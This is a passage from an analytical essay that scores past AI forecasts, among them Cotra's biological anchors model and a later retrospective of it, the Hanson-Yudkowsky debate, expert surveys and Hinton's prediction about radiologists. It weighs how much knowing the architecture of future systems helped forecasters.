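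We can't tell from the human case which of these explanations is right, because brain size, brain organisation and culture all changed in the same lineage, and each probably made the others more useful. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and died out, but we don't know how much their brains otherwise differed or whether there were simply too few Neanderthals. The human case is also subject to a selection effect, since only a species that has made the transition can ask how likely it was. AI researchers can vary a network's size and design separately, so their experiments are better evidence about AI than a single transition that nobody can repeat.

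## Forecasts that can now be scored

Several forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. Some forecasters deliberately ignored how future systems would be built, and others based their forecasts on it, so their records give a rough test of which approach works better. Most of the forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, and very few were about its effects on society.

### Cotra's biological anchors

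In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when AI would become transformative, without knowing what design it would have. She assumed that progress depends mainly on training compute, so she estimated when somebody could afford enough of it. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, goes through the calculation.

The first step is to estimate how much computation a human brain does. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its neurons, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If each signal counts as one operation, the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra assumed that AI would use computation ten times less efficiently than nature, which raises the estimate for AI to 10¹⁶ operations a second.

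The second step estimates how much computation it would take to train a network of that size. At ten operations per parameter, the network would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Cotra estimated from the scaling of past projects that training it would take at least 10³⁰ operations. The total depends on how long the model has to act before its performance can be judged. A few seconds or minutes may be enough to judge a sentence, but judging a business plan could take years. Lengthening this "horizon" from minutes to hours multiplies the total by 1,000, and lengthening it to years multiplies it by another 1,000.

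Cotra also tried three quite different anchors. One counts a child's upbringing as training, at 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds. Another counts all the computation in the nervous systems of every animal that ever lived:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ operations a second = 10⁴¹

The last treats the human genome as a very small set of parameters that takes a very long time to train.

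| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

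The third step compares these totals with what a developer could afford. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years.

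Together these trends give the yearly growth in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods that use it. If R is the compute required, A is the compute affordable today and g is the yearly growth factor, the wait is

log(R/A) / log g

years. Cotra's full model did this for every anchor, with wide ranges and growth that slowed over time. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

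### Would a new method void the calculation?

Yudkowsky thought Cotra's approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Moravec was almost exactly right about the hardware. In 2008 it reached the speed he had projected, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra could answer that Moravec left out the computation needed for training, which she included. Yudkowsky argued that she might have left out something just as large. He also noted that the brain uses about 20 watts, and that nobody would predict the date of AGI from when computers could draw 20 watts.

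He also argued that a steady rate of algorithmic progress cannot capture a change of method. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, a developer using only techniques from 2017 or earlier should have needed only about twice the compute to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The later experiments with LSTMs suggest that the developer would have needed far more.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano gave figures for computer chess that explain why people read the same history differently. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner did, and with modern hardware, over 1,000 times less. By that comparison, hardware seems much more important. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old software up to the standard of 2015, so by that measure better software was essential.

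Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that Cotra estimated when building transformative AI by brute force would become affordable, without assuming that anyone would build it that way. Somebody might find a cheaper method first. A new paradigm would usually make AI arrive earlier, so her date is a soft upper bound. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

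This is a good answer if the brute-force route would eventually work, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected the exact GPT architecture, trained with 2021 methods, to level off at about the capability he imagined GPT-4 would have. Transformers have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but most of the best ones also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and many use modified attention, so Yudkowsky could fairly say that they are not the exact design he meant. Karnofsky expected something "not too far off" that design to succeed, and his forecast has held up better so far.

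Karnofsky also accepts that a shortage of suitable training data could delay AI for reasons outside the model. He reads the forecast as an upper bound of 2060, which makes it harder to score because it can't be proved wrong before then. Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate, so it could prove too early or too late.

### What the growth figures showed

More than five years of data now exist on the growth rates behind Cotra's forecast, though the date she forecast can't be scored yet because there is no agreement that transformative AI has arrived. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, relies on a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 using Epoch AI's figures. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox's comparison puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold a year.

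The forecasters were close on spending and the price of compute, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They didn't account for companies training their models for longer. Their big mistake was to expect methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%, meaning efficiency roughly tripled each year.

The retrospective doesn't quantify the effect of each mistake, but its figures are enough to calculate it. Dividing the expected total of 3.6 by 1.3 for better methods leaves about 2.8 for physical compute. Physical compute actually grew 3.6-fold, coincidentally the same as the expected total. The table shows how long it would take to go from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to 10³⁵, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude, after correcting one rate or both.

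| Rates used | Yearly growth | Years needed | Starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Correct physical compute only | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Correct methods only | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| Both correct | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the error came from underestimating progress in methods. The first row gives 2042 rather than 2052 because this calculation keeps growth constant, while Cotra expected it to slow. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, the result was 2030.

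Cotra could still be right about the slowdown. If physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year for almost 12 years, the largest training run would use about three million times as much as GPT-3 did, and companies may run out of money or electricity before then. The retrospective calls her 2050s date implausible mainly because most forecasters now expect AGI sooner, but their forecasts haven't come true yet either.

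### How Cotra came to underestimate methods

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She based her estimate of it mostly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute later image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, which meant the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a well-defined task such as recognising images, but nobody could yet train a transformative model.

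The retrospective argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task by then, and that measured progress can be ten times faster on a hard task. Christiano's chess figures show the same pattern, which also fits the finding that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates that support a figure of about threefold a year. Epoch AI's halving time of eight months means 2.8-fold a year, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold.

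So Cotra's forecast did not need to name an architecture. She extended trends in spending, prices and efficiency, and foresaw the kind of progress that followed better than most of her critics did. But her largest error was about methods, which include architecture. Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of transformers and LSTMs, published the same year as her report, gave forecasters a reason to doubt that a rate measured on old image classifiers would hold for the largest language models. Knowing about architecture would have helped forecasters estimate a growth rate, even if they had no idea which design would come next.

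It was also hard to find the mistake by changing the model's inputs. In 2022 *Biological Anchors* changed the weights, the limit on spending, economic growth, the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of those changes cancelled out, and none put algorithmic progress anywhere near threefold a year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated the main growth rates as fixed numbers. He also guessed correctly that methods would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data.

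Yudkowsky's record on the same question is mixed. He was right to expect that Cotra's dates would look too late, because he thought either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better long before the 2050s. According to the retrospective, deep learning seems to be succeeding early, no new paradigm of the kind he had in mind has appeared, and the reasoning models of 2024 are a smaller change. Chollet and colleagues consider those models a much bigger change, so on their view Yudkowsky's new paradigm may already be here. A forecast that "the paradigm will change" is very hard to score unless the forecaster says in advance what would count as a change.

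### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

Yudkowsky had argued about similar questions with Hanson between 2008 and 2013, in blog posts and in a 2011 live debate. "Architecture" had a broader meaning in those exchanges. It covered the whole design of a thinking system, as opposed to what the system knows (its "content") and the hardware it runs on.

Yudkowsky thought that perhaps about ten deep insights separated existing programs from human-level AI. He thought a program that found them could improve itself very quickly, even in somebody's basement. He guessed that a mind as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe on one from 1996. Hanson expected progress to come from thousands of small improvements, huge stores of knowledge and cheaper hardware. He thought AI systems would improve together as part of an economy, so no single one would suddenly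 get far ahead.

A 2023 review went through about 700 pages of the debate and picked out claims that later events had tested.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI programs or computer copies of human brains? | AI programs | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
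| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, once designs became standard | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one system help others? | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
| Would better algorithms matter more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much, with the right design | Yes, a great deal | Unclear |
| Would progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Unclear |

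The review concluded that Hanson had done a little better, or perhaps much better, depending on how the questions are weighted. It gave particular weight to compute. AlexNet succeeded by running an old design on faster processors, which is close to what Hanson described and far from a mind running on a 1996 desktop.

Readers disputed several of the verdicts. On sharing, the review noted that developers can sometimes usefully combine two networks by averaging their weights. But this usually works only if the two began as copies of the same network, and companies still train most new models from scratch, so some readers gave that point to Yudkowsky. Another thought the review was too favorable to Hanson, who seemed to expect that each skill would need its own engineering. If so, a single network that learns to translate, write programs and answer medical questions should have surprised him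 a great deal.

Readers also disagreed about compute. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have made faster progress with the 2017 transformer paper than with modern chips, because they had no method that could use the chips well. Another pointed out that a small language model can run on a laptop, even though training it takes far more computing power. That supports Yudkowsky's claim only weakly, because the models that fit on a laptop in 2023 were much weaker than the best ones, and he had meant a machine that could also learn.

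The verdict on human knowledge can depend heavily on the example. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed it as strong evidence for his side. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to need little content. Large language models then became far more general than AlphaGo Zero by learning from vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's view much better.

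Yudkowsky later said that reality had gone even further in his direction than he had argued. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed to start generalising, and by how fast they improved with more compute. The simplicity of the architectures counts against Hanson, but the gains from compute count against Yudkowsky's own claim that algorithms would matter more than hardware. The review also found no clear prediction in the debate that simple architectures would generalise widely.

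Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted the combination that produced today's systems, a fairly simple network with vast amounts of compute and human text. Yudkowsky thought design mattered most and expected it to reduce the need for compute and human text. Hanson expected compute and knowledge to matter, but he thought people might have to write much of the knowledge down by hand, as Cyc's makers did. In 2008, Hanson's view would have better prepared a forecaster for the size of the data centres, and Yudkowsky's for a single system that could do so many things.

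### Surveys of experts

Surveys don't rely on one person's model, but their record is not much better. In a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This forecast is about methods and has the same problem as Yudkowsky's. If a company reaches AGI with a transformer, reinforcement learning and an elaborate harness, respondents could disagree about whether that counts as scaling up "current approaches", and so about whether the forecast was wrong.

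Survey forecasts are easier to compare over time when they give dates. A 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues gave a median of about 2062 for AI that could outperform people at all tasks. A similar survey in 2022 gave 2060, and another in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, gave 2047, 13 years earlier. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023, researchers gave a median of 2116 for when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task.

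The Forecasting Research Institute has compared some forecasts from its 2022 tournament with what happened. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions) gave an average chance of 2.3% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. One unlikely result doesn't prove that a probability was wrong, but even the specialists, who knew more about the technology, had thought this one unlikely.

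The institute's 2026 panel gave a median chance of 80% that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, an AI must do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every job that is mainly non-physical. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect these dates to move earlier, but it gives only weak support for any particular new date, because doing well on benchmarks is much easier than meeting this definition.

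More specialised forecasters have been revising their dates too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in three months Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts about software engineering in January 2026 and thought a month later that they were much too conservative. These revisions show how quickly opinion is moving, but they are not scores, because a new date may be less accurate than the old one.

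### Forecasts of impact

Almost all these forecasts concern capability, including some that seem to be about society. Cotra's date for transformative AI, for example, is the date when the compute to train it would become affordable. Somebody would still have to pay for the training, the training would have to work, and people would have to use the result. She expected her model to be too optimistic in the short run, partly because testing and regulation might cause delays even when the compute was affordable.

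The automated coder is closer to a forecast of impact. AI Futures Project defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That depends on what the AI is worth to an employer, not on a test score. But companies may never face that choice, and the milestone is a weak guide to how many programmers will have jobs. The group also uses revenue as a forecasting anchor, which is easier to check because companies have reason to track it.

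One of Cotra's successful forecasts, that companies would spend far more on training AI, concerned events outside the laboratory. In 2020, someone could have used this forecast to predict more work for electricians and chip makers without knowing whether the data centres would run transformers. It would have been much less useful for predicting what AI companies' customers would do with the trained models.

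In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind AlexNet, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. This well-known forecast was wrong, even though Hinton understood convolutional networks as well as anyone. Programs did become very good at spotting particular diseases in scans, but American hospitals were short of radiologists in 2025. Hinton later said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Someone familiar with that work could have made a better prediction than someone who knew only how the network worked or only how well it scored.
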